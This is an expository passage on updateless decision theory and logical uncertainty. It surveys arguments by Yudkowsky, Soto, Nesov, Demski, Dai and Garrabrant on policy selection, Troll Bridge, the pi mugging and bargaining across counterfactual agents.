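Yudkowsky disagreed with the description of UDT agents as afraid of information. For an updateless agent, he said, learning means responding to new information as her past self would have wanted, so she never needs to stay ignorant unless someone punishes her for learning itself. Unlike the agents for whom Good's theorem fails, she can look at free information and still carry out her best policy.

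Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever she likes, but argued that her prior still has to determine which of her actions should depend on which facts. No rule does this well for every prior. She can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, others can take advantage of it, and if it doesn't, she is still following her prior.

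Yudkowsky is right about an agent with a good prior and enough time to compare policies. Soto's reply matters because real agents have neither. An agent who knew that only a quiz host would ever ask about a certain digit could plan to calculate it for the quiz and ignore it everywhere else, but real agents can't list every situation in which a fact might help or hurt them.

Soto also compares an updateless agent to a gambler who maximizes expected wealth by staking everything on favorable bets and is likely to go broke eventually. An agent who keeps learning may last longer because she doesn't stake everything on her first opinions, although she may lose resources to others who exploit her.

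### Choosing early and using the knowledge later

Nesov suggested separating the choice of a policy from its use. The agent first chooses a policy for responding to a fact. She may already know the fact, but she doesn't use it to make this choice. She then applies the policy to what she knows.

This handles the agent-simulates-predictor problem. Before using the forecast, she chooses the policy of taking one box if the forecast is that she will. She then looks at the forecast and follows her policy, as in transparent Newcomb. The weak predictor only has to follow the first, simpler part of her reasoning.

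Demski proposed a formal version in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). A logical inductor, an algorithm described by Garrabrant and his colleagues, runs for a short time and chooses a policy. It then runs for much longer, and the policy determines how to act on the improved beliefs. Suppose calculating the digit of pi takes ten minutes. An inductor that chooses its policy after five minutes will probably choose to pay Omega, while one that chooses after fifteen minutes will choose to refuse.

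The result therefore depends on when the first stage ends. If it ends too early, the policy rests on nearly arbitrary beliefs, and if it ends too late, the agent already knows what she would have liked to ignore. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about when to end the first stage. In *Predictable Exploration*, he considers adding more stages, in which the agent decides how to decide how to decide, but she still has to trust some stage to go first.

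Choosing early doesn't help in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent that never takes an action gets no evidence about its results, so some agents are designed to try actions at random occasionally. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of these experiments, and otherwise lets it cross. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the statement "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing is dangerous and stays away, even if it began with sensible beliefs. An early stage might not find the proof, but Demski's method gives that stage more time as total thinking time grows, so it eventually will.

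### A contract with someone who could not exist

Nesov also suggested treating different states of knowledge as parties to a contract. In the pi mugging, one agent has worked out that the digit is even and is facing Omega. A second, hypothetical agent has worked out that it is odd and would receive the reward. A third agent doesn't know the digit. The first has no reason of her own to negotiate with the second, because she knows the second is impossible. But the third takes both of them seriously, and the first takes the third seriously, so the first can reach an agreement with the second through the third.

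Such agreements might cover only certain problems, and each agent would join the ones relevant to her. She wouldn't need a single prior of unexplained origin that governs everything she does.

Dai had described a stranger bargain in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). An AI that cares only about paperclips controls a universe that can hold either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If a certain digit of pi had been different, an AI that cares only about staples would have controlled a universe that could hold either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. Before learning the digit, both would have expected to gain by promising that whichever got control would hand it to the other. They never made this promise, but the staple AI now asks the paperclip AI to act as if they had.

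Dai used the example to ask how people with different goals should build an AI together. They could agree now on how much weight to give each person's goals, though the weights may look wrong to them once they know more mathematics. They could let the AI set the weights later, when it knows the relevant facts. Or they could bargain as if they knew less than they do, which is in effect what the staple maximizer proposes.

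A contract of this kind works only if the informed agent cares what the uninformed agent would have agreed to. If the uninformed agent is her earlier self, this raises the familiar question of why she should follow her earlier policy. If she was never that agent, her reason to care seems even weaker.

### What a formal account would need

A logically updateless agent needs a prior good enough to act on. An agent that has just begun to reason may believe almost anything about mathematics, and if it sticks to those beliefs, it may act absurdly forever. Demski and colleagues think an updateless agent should behave as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to.

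In one version of the mugging, Omega uses a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. On heads Omega asks for $10, and on tails it pays $100 if she would have paid on heads. Whether she should use the evidence from the practice tosses depends on how Omega predicts her choice. If Omega considers what she would have done after seeing the same practice tosses, she should pay only if her updated probability of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses it is 9/10, so she pays, and after ten in ten it is 11/12, so she refuses. If Omega instead averages over all the practice results she might have seen, she should pay whatever results she saw.

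An observation is harder to define when an agent learns by thinking, because she may change many of her probabilities without proving any new statement. Demski and his colleagues therefore treat her complete set of beliefs as the observation, and a policy as a rule that assigns an action to each set. But a statement describing all her future beliefs is far longer than any to which a logical inductor has yet assigned a probability. *Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, a later post in the *UDT1.01* series, proposes that the early agent keep an algorithm for answering her future self's questions instead of a fixed table of probabilities.

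Her beliefs about these long statements must also fit together. For example, if she expects a general rule to hold, she should expect it to hold in each particular case. Her expectation for the sum of two quantities should also equal the sum of her expectations for each. Demski and his colleagues conjecture that conditions like these would let them adapt Dai's original algorithm to logical uncertainty, but they haven't proved it. Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT for logical inductors in 2023, which Demski and his colleagues describe as not very good.

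Garrabrant tried to build an updateless agent from universal inductors, which are related to logical inductors. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains that he failed because the agent was uncertain about which logical theory it was in, when it needed to be uncertain about the results of computations. An agent could be undecided between two sets of axioms that both imply that the 10,000th digit of pi is even, and this uncertainty would give it no reason to pay Omega.

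Finally, the account has to define what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. In the biased-coin mugging, she can decide how far to update because it is clear which evidence Omega considers. When she has calculated the digit herself, Omega might change only the result or also the steps that led to it, and she can't tell whether paying is the better policy until she knows which.
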